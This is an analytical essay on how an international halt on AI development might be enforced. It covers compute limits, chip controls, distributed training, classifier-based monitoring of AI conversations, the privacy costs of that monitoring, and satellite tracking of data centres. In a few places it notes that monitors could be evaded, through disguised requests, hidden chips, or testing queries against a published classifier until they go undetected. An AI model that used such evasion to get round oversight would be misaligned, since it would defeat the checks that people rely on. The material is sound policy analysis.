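How much time the ban would add depends on how much research continues despite it. Scher guessed that 1% to 10% of the research effort would survive. Suppose 10% does, and progress slows in proportion, so that ten years under the ban lower the limit as much as one year without it. A threefold yearly fall then becomes a fall of 3^0.1, or about 1.12-fold, and the limit takes 40 years rather than four to reach a gaming card. With a tenfold yearly fall, it takes 19 years rather than two.

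The assumption that progress slows in proportion to research effort could be wrong in either direction. A smaller group would presumably try the most promising ideas first, so cutting effort to a tenth might leave well over a tenth of the progress. But if better data explains most of the recent gains, a ban looks more effective. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. An industry that large cannot operate in secret or be replaced by researchers at home.

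Averages also don't show the worst case, a sudden discovery. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer delivered about two years of ordinary progress at once. A steady decline would give governments years of warning, but another discovery of that size might give them almost none. They could not reverse it either. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sorts the ways governments might lose the power to restrain AI by how easily they could recover. Untracked hardware is difficult to deal with later, but a published algorithm is almost impossible to withdraw.

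Nuclear controls offer a partly reassuring precedent. Governments stop people from developing bombs but let physicists build and write about new lasers, even though lasers can in principle enrich uranium. Scientists have explored laser enrichment since the 1970s without finding a radically cheaper route to a weapon, which is part of the reason the controls have survived while leaving basic research largely free. AI training, by contrast, has been getting cheaper for more than a decade.

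### Halting chip improvement

Faster chips would not change the 16-chip limit, which is a fixed amount of computing speed, but they would change who could afford to reach it. Astral Codex Ten puts the fall in the price of computation at 30% a year. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the same speed would cost

$500,000 × 0.7^10 ≈ $14,000

after ten years, and about $2,400 after fifteen. Even with every algorithm frozen, a halt that lasted for decades would end with the largest permitted private cluster on sale in electronics shops.

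Governments could prevent this by freezing the hardware as well. The MIRI draft's research ban already covers AI chips, and the Executive Council could also cap the number produced each year. Few companies can make such chips, so this is probably the easiest part of the decline to stop, and governments could do it without inspecting homes.

The effect on ordinary electronics is harder to judge. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects minimal effects on consumer hardware, because AI chips differ visibly from phone chips even when the same factories make both. That is a fair description of 2025, but makers of laptops and phones are adding circuits for the kind of arithmetic AI chips do, to transcribe speech or complete sentences on the device. If this continues for twenty years, a rule against better AI chips could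 be hard to distinguish from a rule against better laptops. The supplement also says that plans which do not stop AI soon would require people to give up more personal freedom.

### Chips that run only approved programs

Another proposal would keep powerful chips on sale but design them to run only approved software. The chip would check each program's digital signature before running it. iPhones and game consoles already do this, and few of their owners find it oppressive. A law might apply only to AI chips above a certain price, so people could still run any software they liked on ordinary processors.

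In that narrow form the rule would affect few households, but it would annoy film studios, engineers and scientists, who use the same chips for graphics and simulations and write their own programs. The technology is also less ready than the comparison with phones suggests. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls able to withstand a competent state, and that estimate was for chips in data centres, where inspectors can check for tampering. At home, a person who wanted to defeat the controls would always have access to the chip, and older chips would have no such controls.

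A larger worry is who would hold the signing keys. A console maker decides what runs on its console, but a customer who dislikes this can buy an ordinary computer. If a law extended the requirement to ordinary computers, the approving body could block any program, including an encrypted messenger or an AI that a government disliked. This would be a considerable power over private life, though "surveillance" is perhaps the wrong word because nobody would be reading people's files. The proposal is attractive as long as unrestricted computers remain legal, but allowing them is safe only while they are too weak to undermine the halt.

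### Linking home devices together

Somebody might link many home computers to make up for the weakness of each one. But home connections are far too slow for the constant updates that ordinary training needs, and small devices have too little memory to hold a large model. Astral Codex Ten therefore calls the economics of combining them "punishing". It reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. There are several billion of these, so a cheat would need hundreds of millions. The Chinese government might conceivably enlist that many, but it could not do so in secret.

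Plan A's estimate is convincing for now, but the decline in the table would weaken it. If the computation needed for the same model fell tenfold a year for three years, a few hundred thousand devices would be enough, and a large company owns that many. The estimate is also for a frontier model, while the MIRI ceiling is far below the frontier.

As of July 2026, Astral Codex Ten put the largest successful training run across scattered sites at about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and that run used proper AI chips rather than home computers. For a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the larger 2026 Claude models, 0.1% is 10^23 FLOP, and the MIRI draft's ceiling is only ten times higher. This record therefore supports Plan A, which is concerned with rivals at the frontier, much better than it supports the draft's low ceiling.

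Scattered AI chips are the more immediate problem. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that the 16-chip limit alone would not stop a well-funded developer, and recommends adding memory limits, chip tracking and whistleblower protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had already concluded more generally that if small clusters can work together, someone has to monitor them.

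Each possible response moves the monitoring closer to private life. Barnett would start by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would mostly affect sellers. If that proved too weak, governments could lower the size limit further, which he says would make tracking more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for traffic that resembles distributed training, or give that job to intelligence agencies. The providers would have to screen everyone's traffic, and a competent cheat might still evade them.

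In 2026, training a frontier model still takes specialised chips in enormous buildings, so governing it does not require control of every personal computer. The scholar Milton Mueller rejects this approach to governance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats his view as the strongest sceptical position. It reports his argument that AI computation is "just distributed computing", so governing it would take total control of the world's networked computers, which is unrealistic at best. He could become right, because the paper also says the ability to detect large training runs physically could erode within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

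### What Plan A would ask of consumers

Plan A does include one possible restriction on ordinary devices. If rapid economic growth put the production of consumer hardware on course to double, a cheat might gather enough of it to train AI without being noticed. Astral Codex Ten says governments might then have to cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, require new phones and laptops to have chips that cannot train AI, or combine the two by capping only the chips that can. At current rates of growth, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

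In this scheme a buyer would pay something like a tax and would not need a licence. Nobody would take away existing machines or look at what was on them. Plan A would also forbid companies to train new open-weight models, which anyone can download, after 2030, but nobody would search people's computers for old ones. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, regards the tax and the ban on open weights as real losses of freedom. He objects only to the word "dystopia" for rules that apply to chip factories and data centres. He points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check who their customers were, and to certify the physical security of their customers' customers, with hardly any public protest.

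He is right that regulating factories is different from putting cameras in homes, and calling every chip regulation a panopticon makes it harder to notice a real one. But his example can also support the opposing argument. If governments can extend controls along the supply chain without anyone noticing, the public may not notice when those controls reach consumers.

Critics also doubt that governments would use the privacy-preserving version of each tool, which is often still a research project. One example is a chip that proves it is not training AI and reveals nothing else. Governments in a hurry use what exists, which is usually cruder, and they may prefer the cruder tool because it has other uses. A fair assessment of a halt's harms has to include the chance that officials choose badly. This is a reason to finish the privacy-preserving tools before an emergency, though governments might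 still not choose them.

### Running a dangerous model at home

Home computers might matter much sooner for running models that somebody else has trained than for training new ones. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a drive that costs less than a phone. If a model that could do serious harm, or design its own successor, got out, anyone with a small cluster could use it, and Barnett thinks it might be impossible to stop them.

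Once a model has been trained, a ban on research would come too late to stop it, and economies of scale would not help enforcement because running the model does not require linking a hundred million devices. Deleting the model would not be enough, since training leaves copies on many machines and there is no known way to prove to a rival that all of them are gone. Authorities would have to monitor every cluster able to run the model, and these would include smaller and smaller machines as compression improved.

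A freeze can avoid this only by starting before such a model exists. Scher and colleagues, like Barnett, therefore want to act early, and they treat the models of their time as safe to leave in use, though that judgement quickly goes out of date. If a model that people can download becomes too dangerous to leave in use before a halt starts, the halt would begin with the problem that its designers hoped to postpone for decades.

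### Bostrom's wearable monitor

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, takes the argument furthest, though it is about dangerous technology in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people among billions would have used it, and cities could not have survived.

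The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its semi-anarchic default condition. He means a world where states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them too.

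Bostrom illustrates policing strong enough to deal with an easily made bomb with a "freedom tag" that everybody would have to wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones point in several directions and constantly upload encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to an officer, who can question the wearer through the device or send the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover everyone on Earth for less than 1% of world output.

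The design includes some privacy protections. The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both people and machines watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom also suggests dividing control among several independent bodies, all of which would have to consent before the system could operate. He admits that such a system might help a despot crush a rebellion or a majority impose its beliefs, and that building one is risky even for people who never intend to use it fully. He thinks the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is, but he does not say that it outweighs all other considerations.

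*The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) argues that civilisation could also fail because its systems have become too complex and interdependent. Watching individuals would do little to prevent such a collapse, since it could happen without anyone intending harm. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticises the school of thought to which Bostrom belongs for recommending dangerous remedies. It calls for democratic scrutiny of exceptional measures that governments take in the name of survival, because such measures can cause catastrophes themselves.

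Their objection is especially strong here, because many people support a halt to stop a few companies or officials from gaining unlimited power. A world in which one authority could watch everyone would already have much of that problem. The tag would also be poor at detecting forbidden training at home, because a camera around somebody's neck would show them typing but reveal very little about what their computer was calculating. A government would need software inside the machine, which would be cheaper and much less conspicuous than Bostrom's device.

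AI would have to change a great deal to resemble his easy bomb. In his example, the method is public and the materials are in every kitchen before anyone can react. The materials for frontier AI are still in a few hundred buildings, and a state can restrict them without watching the population. His argument applies to AI only if computing needs keep falling until a personal computer is enough.

### What decides the matter

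How far the chip limit would have to fall depends mostly on the length of the halt and on how much research continues despite the ban. If a tenth of progress continues, as assumed earlier, a five-year halt allows as much progress as six months of ordinary research. Even at a tenfold yearly rate, the limit would have to fall only from 16 chips to about five, which is still too high to affect home computers. A thirty-year halt allows as much progress as three ordinary years. The limit would then have to fall to 0.6 of a chip at the threefold rate, which is more than a gaming computer has, or to 0.016 at the tenfold rate, which many laptops would exceed. If permitted AIs did some of the forbidden research, the limit would have to fall sooner.

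A halt would therefore not always have to end in mass surveillance. Such surveillance is much more likely to be needed if the halt lasts several decades or begins after dangerous models are already in circulation. Even then, governments could choose between tightening the rules on factories, extending monitoring to households, and giving up the halt. Scher and colleagues reject household monitoring on moral grounds, and freezing chip production would not undo a discovery that made existing laptops sufficient. Their agreement has no end date, but on these figures it would last only a limited time, and researchers would have to make AI safe before it ended.

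## Would enforcement expose people's conversations with AI?

Most people use AI models that run in companies' data centres rather than on their own machines, so their conversations pass through the buildings that inspectors would watch most closely during a halt. Inspectors could rule out secret training without reading these conversations, but they would need to read them if they also had to stop people from using permitted models for forbidden research.

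### Why a verifier would want to look at prompts

Training an AI model uses far more data and computation than answering a question, so a limit on how much of each can go into a single answer might prevent training without anyone reading the conversations. But such a limit cannot distinguish a request to fix the code of an online shop from a request to fix the code of a new training algorithm, because the two differ only in content.

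Scher therefore suggests running classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on all inference. They would examine users' prompts, the models' answers and the models' use of other software. Many AI companies already do this to catch forbidden uses, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Scher expects it to be much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the classifiers cover all inference.

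Users could also disguise their work, much as they already trick models into ignoring safety rules, or run a model on chips that inspectors had not found.

Governments could avoid looking at prompts by allowing chips to run only models that can't do AI research. But evaluators can't prove that a model lacks this ability, and existing models already help with AI research. So if a freeze left those models in use, governments would have to weaken them or check what people did with them.

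The equipment for detecting secret training could be adapted to check the content of people's conversations with AI. Cankaya describes the system of network taps and sealed re-run facilities as a platform for many kinds of check, including whether anyone is using an approved model for a banned purpose. The system's records can link each step of a model's work to a particular chip and time. To start checking content, inspectors would need new software in the sealed facility but no new cables.

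### The dispute over Plan A

Plan A's reliance on inference monitoring became one of its most disputed features. According to the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would make nearly all inference physically accessible to governments as readable text. In the scenario, people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government that could read inference could read almost everything that matters. The essay compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer. People also could not easily switch to private alternatives, because the plan would ban new advanced models with public weights.

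Plan A's main protection is zero data retention, a rule that providers keep no record of what users typed or received. According to the essay, however, the rule would cover very little. The essay reports three worldwide caps on the computing power that could run under each level of protection.

| Protection | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of the three caps combined |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 | One in a million |
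| Probabilistic zero data retention, presumably meaning that providers keep a random sample | 100 million | 0.1% |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion | 99.9% |

The protection would be larger at first than it looks in the last column. At the start of 2029, the two protected categories could hold half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents, but their share would shrink as new data centres opened.

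A small share of computing power can also handle many conversations. Cankaya estimates that 200,000 AI chips could handle 17 billion requests a day. At that rate, 100,000 could handle about 8.5 billion, or eight or nine a day for each of a billion users. The smallest cap might therefore cover most ordinary chats if people accepted weaker models, which are the only ones the essay allows this protection. It would not cover AI agents that work for hours on a company's accounts or a campaign's strategy, which are the uses of most concern in the essay.

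The essay also objects that nothing enforces the rule. Plan A describes in detail how the United States and China could punish each other for leaving the deal, but gives neither a way to make the other respect its citizens' privacy.

The AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would probably be worse under every alternative except a full shutdown. It argued that under Plan A, more companies in more countries would have frontier AI and the public would see how they trained it, which should make abuses of power harder. It accepted that governments might adopt the plan and later drop its protections, but said the same was true of the other plans. It also conceded that Plan A would still work tolerably well with a much larger share of inference under zero data retention.

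That concession is more useful than the comparison with other plans. If the caps could be much higher, much of the loss of privacy is a choice the planners could reverse. They could reverse it only so far, because they still need to catch people who use legal AIs for covert research. Zero data retention does not settle the conflict between privacy and enforcement. It protects people from later leaks, searches and court orders, but a classifier can still examine a request and raise an alarm before the text is deleted.

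Scott Alexander defends Plan A by pointing to what companies already do. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier because of posts about gun violence. Astral Codex Ten recounts that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. The company's leaders decided that the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan. Alexander concludes that chats are already monitored, as people fear, and that Plan A's rule for consumer AI would be an improvement.

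He is right about the starting point, and private companies have since moved further from zero retention. From June 2026 Anthropic required businesses that used its Claude Fable 5 model to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. It later offered to let companies with zero-retention agreements store the records themselves or with approved cloud providers. But a customer who dislikes one company's policy can try another, and a company's staff cannot arrest anybody. Under a treaty, governments would do the monitoring, and it would be the same for every provider.

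### A billion users and a hundred offenders

For most of history, nobody could have read a billion people's conversations, even with permission. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) describes how surveillance once done manually, one person at a time, is now done in bulk. Language models extend this further because they "don't just capture information, they take meaning from it", according to the online magazine The Argument. They also make mistakes, and most of the people they flag would be innocent, as with lie detector tests on researchers.

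Imagine that a billion people use AI and 100 of them use it for forbidden research. A classifier catches 99% of the offenders and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags

100 × 0.99 = 99 offenders, and

999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 innocent people.

Only about one flagged person in 10,000 has done anything wrong. These error rates are not pessimistic. In 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers designed to block requests for help with weapons, and its model refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic as a result. A version published in January 2026 cut that refusal rate to 0.05%. Forbidden AI research would be harder to recognise than a recipe for nerve gas, because it looks like ordinary programming.

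A second review can remove most of the innocent people. The table shows the results if each further stage keeps 95% of the remaining offenders and wrongly keeps 1% of the innocent.

| Stage | Offenders remaining | Innocent people remaining | Share of those remaining who are offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 99 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Second review | 94 | 10,000 | 1 in 107 |
| Third review | 89 | 100 | Nearly half |

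Human reviewers could do the second stage cheaply. If they spent ten minutes on each person, they would need about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for some 80 people. The more serious problem is that strangers would read the conversations of a million people who had done nothing wrong. If another AI did the second stage, human reviewers would see only about 10,000 cases, but they would depend on the AI to dismiss the rest correctly.

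These figures also depend on the reviews making unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. Some people would trigger every review because their work, though legal, resembles the forbidden kind. Suppose 100,000 of the million flagged people are students and engineers who train small, permitted models, and the second review clears only half of them. Then 59,000 innocent people would remain after that review instead of 10,000, and 50,000 of them would be these students and engineers.

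The calculation above assumes that each person is judged once, but classifiers usually judge each request, which makes an even larger difference to the number of false alarms. At 17 billion requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 17 million a day. To keep the total to a million a year, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in six million requests.

A verifier could deal with false alarms by investigating only accounts that set off many. Somebody who makes 3,000 innocent requests a year would set off about three false alarms, and if the errors were random, the chance of 30 would be negligible. An offender who made 1,500 forbidden requests would set off about 150 alarms even if the classifier caught only one in ten. But an engineer who made 3,000 legal requests would also set off 150 if 5% of them looked suspicious. The threshold would therefore protect users from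 random errors, but not from being flagged because their legal work resembles forbidden work. It would also require the system to keep at least a running count for each user, which is hard to reconcile with zero data retention.

### Checking a sample

Whether every request needs checking depends on whom the verifier has to catch. If 100 individuals each made 3,000 forbidden requests a year, they would account for about one request in 20 million on Cankaya's fleet. A verifier that sampled at random would have to check about 60 million requests to have a 95% chance of finding one of theirs, and it would have to classify every request to catch all 100 people.

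A covert project that could threaten the freeze would probably use AI much more heavily. If it ran 10,000 AI agents that each made 10,000 requests a day, those 100 million requests would be about 0.6% of the fleet's traffic. About 500 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 500 checks a day would produce about one false alarm every two days.

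The project could disguise its requests, run its agents on hidden chips or ask the legal model only its hardest questions. Sampling would miss a researcher who needed a single good idea. But the same tricks would weaken a system that read everything, and a lone researcher would still need chips to use the idea. For a freeze, random sampling therefore seems a better first choice than classifying every conversation. The case for checking every request is stronger when the aim is to catch individuals who want to build weapons.

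### A scope that both sides sign

Any classifier that can look for AI research can also look for political opposition. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, addresses the fact that people under monitoring have no technical way to check that its real scope matches the stated one. It proposes a protocol between a monitor, such as an AI laboratory, and a monitored party, such as a company that uses the laboratory's model:

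1. The two parties write a Plan that defines what the monitoring may look for, and both sign it.
2. An open-source language model, which both can examine, serves as the classifier. It runs in a trusted execution environment, the sealed area of a chip described earlier, which certifies the program it is running.
3. The classifier carries out the Plan and never evaluates a query outside its scope. A laboratory that had signed a Plan to look for weapons research could not ask which of the company's staff were looking for new jobs.
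4. The laboratory receives the monitoring results it needs, and the company can verify that the monitoring stayed within the Plan.
5. Neither party can change the scope alone. Any change takes fresh signatures from both.

The sealed environment is mainly meant to let a laboratory monitor for safety while respecting a customer's zero-retention agreement. It could also help with a freeze by letting a government learn that somebody had asked a model for forbidden research, without giving the government a searchable archive of everything else. It could keep the running count for each account too, and reveal it only if the count passed the agreed threshold.

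Signatures do not make the classifier more accurate, so they would not reduce a million false alarms, though all of those alarms would concern the agreed subject. A Plan written in ordinary language is also open to interpretation. "Research that advances general AI capabilities" could cover a doctoral thesis or a bug report. Publishing the classifier lets people check it for bias, but it also lets a covert project test disguised requests on its own copy until they go undetected.

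It is also unclear who would sign a Plan on the public's behalf. Unlike a large company, which can refuse a Plan it dislikes, a person with a chatbot account can only accept the terms or leave. Under a treaty, the signatures might come from a government and an AI company, and if both wanted broader monitoring, the protocol would allow it. Preventing that would require a third signature, from a data-protection authority or a court.

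In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues more generally that governments can protect privacy while preventing misuse. The sealed environment could force every request through safety filters and access controls without letting the operator read it. Commercial demand could pay for much of the development, because Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company called Tinfoil already run private AI services on this principle. In these services, the user's device checks the chip's certificate, then sets up an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed environment.

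Such a certificate proves only which program is running. As Gloria Z points out, someone must still read the program to learn whether it guarantees privacy or ensures that the operator keeps everything. The protection also ends when data leaves the sealed environment. If a private assistant running in one sends its questions to Anthropic's Claude, Anthropic can still see them. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest weakness of sealed environments.

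### What happened when companies tried to scan private messages

Governments and companies have already argued over a similar proposal, to search private photos and messages for images of child sexual abuse. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Apple would learn nothing about photos that did not match, and its staff would see an account's matches only once there were about 30. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. It would use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions, to stop a single government from adding other pictures to the list.

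Apple's design was careful and had a narrow purpose that almost everybody supports, but it failed within weeks. More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to abandon it. Developers extracted the matching software from iPhones and produced unrelated images with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, dropped it in December 2022, and later explained that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance.

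A search for forbidden AI research would lack the best safeguard in Apple's software, which checked photos against a list of known images and so did not have to interpret new ones. New research would not be on any list, so a classifier would have to interpret it.

Interpretation can go wrong even when people check the result. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's groin for a doctor who needed to see an infection. Google's software flagged the photos, and the company closed his accounts and reported him, even though its staff are supposed to review flagged images before reporting them. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google would not restore the accounts. In 2024 Germany's federal police received about 200,000 reports of suspected abuse material, mostly from American companies through a central clearing house. They found that nearly half described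 nothing criminal under German law.

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order companies, including encrypted messaging services, to search for known and new images of child sexual abuse and for attempts to groom children. Critics called the proposal "chat control". In November 2023 the European Parliament voted to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages and to limit the orders to people or groups under suspicion. The member states disagreed for three years before settling, in November 2025, on a negotiating position that dropped compulsory scanning and would let companies continue to scan voluntarily.

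Supporters of a freeze can fairly reply that an AI company, unlike a service that carries encrypted messages, has to process users' words to answer them. A filter in its data centre need not break any encryption or search anyone's phone, so the technical objection is weaker than it was in Apple's case. The political objection is harder to dismiss. Elected governments struggled for years to require scanning even for a crime that nobody defends, and a ban on AI research would start with much less public agreement that the conduct is wrong.

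### Compulsory searches in American law

*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that under American law, online companies must report child abuse material when they find it but have no duty to look for it. Courts have upheld this arrangement because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. One appeals court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". A freeze would probably go beyond mandated reporting, because a treaty that ordered AI companies to classify every request would require them to search.

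Banking law is a more favourable precedent. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to record customers' transactions and report some of them. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, noting that the law covered specific kinds of transaction and that the government still needed legal process to see the records. Under a doctrine from the same decade, people generally lose their claim to privacy in information they give to a company.

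More recent cases have weakened that doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected records of a mobile phone's location even though the phone company held them. Lower courts now consider how revealing the information is, how much of it there is, and whether people can avoid producing it. Chatbot conversations can be more intimate than a list of places, and more than a billion people use AI. In 2025, de Mello Barreto thought the case for protection was weakest on whether people can avoid producing the information, because they choose to type a question, but expected this to change as AI became part of standard work tools. Blanket monitoring could then be constitutionally suspect. A system that looked only for defined catastrophic risks, passed on only flagged conversations and deleted the rest would have a better chance of being upheld.

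### Chilling effects

People who know they might be watched may avoid legal subjects as well as illegal ones. Jon Penney tested this in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by the American government. Penney found 48 Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and compared their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014.

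Views had been rising before the disclosures, then dropped suddenly by 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and continued to decline. Views of popular articles on other subjects did not fall in a similar way. Reading about al-Qaeda or car bombs is legal, and the government had not threatened Wikipedia's readers.

The study cannot show why any individual stopped reading. News also affects what people look up, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures. But *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, found a similar pattern in Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners before and after June 2013. Searches fell most for terms that people rated as sensitive both personally and in relation to the government, and part of the decline was in searches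 about health.

The decline in health searches suggests that people would also become cautious about subjects that were not under surveillance. Even if a government promised that its classifier looked only for AI research, users who did not know or believe this might still hesitate to ask a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage. Being able to verify what the classifier looked for might reassure some of them, but most would have to trust an expert's assessment.

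The effect would probably be strongest among people whose legal work resembles the forbidden kind, since they would have good reason to fear a false alarm. They include the alignment researchers who are supposed to use the time a halt provides. To learn how a model might deceive its makers, they train models, alter them and invent new ways to test them. Much of this would be hard for a classifier to distinguish from an attempt to build a better model. If researchers avoided the experiments that look most suspicious, the halt would have to last longer.

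## Could the public do the watching?

In every arrangement described so far, governments do the monitoring or order companies to do it. This is a weakness if a government breaks the agreement. A rival's inspectors would want to expose a government that cheated alone, but two governments could both run secret projects and tolerate each other's. An intelligence agency might also discover a violation and keep quiet to protect its source. The MIRI draft relies on such agencies. Scher and colleagues expect large data centres to be easy to verify because the agencies probably already know where they are. The public would have to trust the agencies unless people could check for themselves.

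### Watching from below

The engineer Steve Mann, who builds wearable cameras, calls this kind of watching sousveillance, from the French for "below" and "to watch". Mann, Nolan and Wellman's *Sousveillance* (2003) describes it as people using technology to observe those in authority. Its best-known example is George Holliday, who filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King in 1991. A state jury convicted none of the officers, but a federal jury later convicted two.

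Mann and his co-authors distrust laws that merely regulate surveillance, because organisations still hold the recordings and individuals have little power over them. The same complaint applies to a treaty that limits what inspectors may do with people's data.

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the physicist and novelist David Brin argues that surveillance technology will spread whatever anyone does, and that the greatest danger is too few people controlling it. He thinks nobody has ever succeeded in stopping the powerful from watching others, and he wants citizens to insist on seeing as much as the powerful do, which he calls reciprocal transparency.

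According to Wikiwand's *The Transparent Society*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called this idea a myth in 2008 because it ignores how much power differs between the people who get the information. When a police officer demands your identification, seeing the officer's in return gives you no comparable power. Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* replied that markets, science and democracy all work better when the people in them know more. Holliday's video gives both arguments some support, because it exposed the officers but only a court could punish them.

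Officials can also use the language of sousveillance to justify ordinary surveillance. In 2016 Baltimore's police secretly flew a plane whose cameras could follow everyone in public view across the city, and the trial programme ended in scandal. Snyder (*Big Brother's Bigger Brother*, 2020) recounts how community organisers revived the programme in 2020, partly by presenting it as a way to track police officers. A federal appeals court ruled against the programme in 2021.

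### What outsiders can already see

Private groups have used satellite images to study nuclear weapons programmes since the early 1990s, when American and Russian firms began selling the images. More recently, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* reports, a group called the Open Nuclear Network used commercial images to reveal new tunnels and drilling at China's Lop Nur test site.

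Large data centres are easier to study than tunnels because they need so much cooling. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a free public database of 13 large American sites that Epoch AI launched in November 2025. By December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts find these sites through news reports, company announcements and social media, then look for them in satellite images. Rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat the units can remove, and therefore how much power the computers can use.

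The analysts can check their estimates against public records. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often list the number and size of the generators. For one building at a Google site in Omaha, the analysts' estimate of cooling capacity almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147. They expect their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time.

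### How outsiders measured a Chinese data centre

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied this method to one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Their article and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a dated log of the site's construction, set out the steps:

1. Satellite images showed three groups of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One group had few cooling towers, so the analysts concluded that it was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out.
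2. Four finished buildings in the other groups had dense cooling equipment. From its type, size and number, the analysts estimated that the computers inside could use up to 286 megawatts.
3. They looked for signs of activity. Moving fans left coloured smears in the images, water vapour appeared above a cooling tower, and cars stood outside one building. Three buildings seemed to be in use by August 2026, and the fourth did not.
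4. Reports put the share of occupied racks in the area at about 76%. That reduces 286 megawatts to about 217, of which the three working buildings account for 170.
5. The dates when the buildings opened, combined with estimates of Huawei's chip sales, suggested that they held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Since a 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100, the total came to about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

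The 90% range for the site's capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. This is precise enough to show that the site is far smaller than SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 14 times its estimated capacity. But the ends of the range differ by 105,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a forbidden training run of 10^24 FLOP in under seven hours at 40% utilisation.

Satellite images also can't show what the chips are calculating. They would be more useful in a halt that switched large data centres off completely, because a journalist with a recent image could see whether the fans were still turning. The public would need frequent images, because an operator might restart the machines between them. Epoch AI had seven high-resolution images of Horinger by August 2026.

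### What stays out of sight

It is hard to tell from above what some buildings contain. A standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside. Many sites below 100 megawatts never make the news, and outsiders often can't tell which AI company is renting a site they have found.

Visibility also varies greatly between countries. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. The biggest tenant doesn't file accounts with the American regulator, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese. The authors' firm, SemiAnalysis, tracked more than 1,000 Chinese facilities to produce its own estimate. But it sells its data to companies (Federation of American Scientists,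 *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*), so most citizens can't use it.

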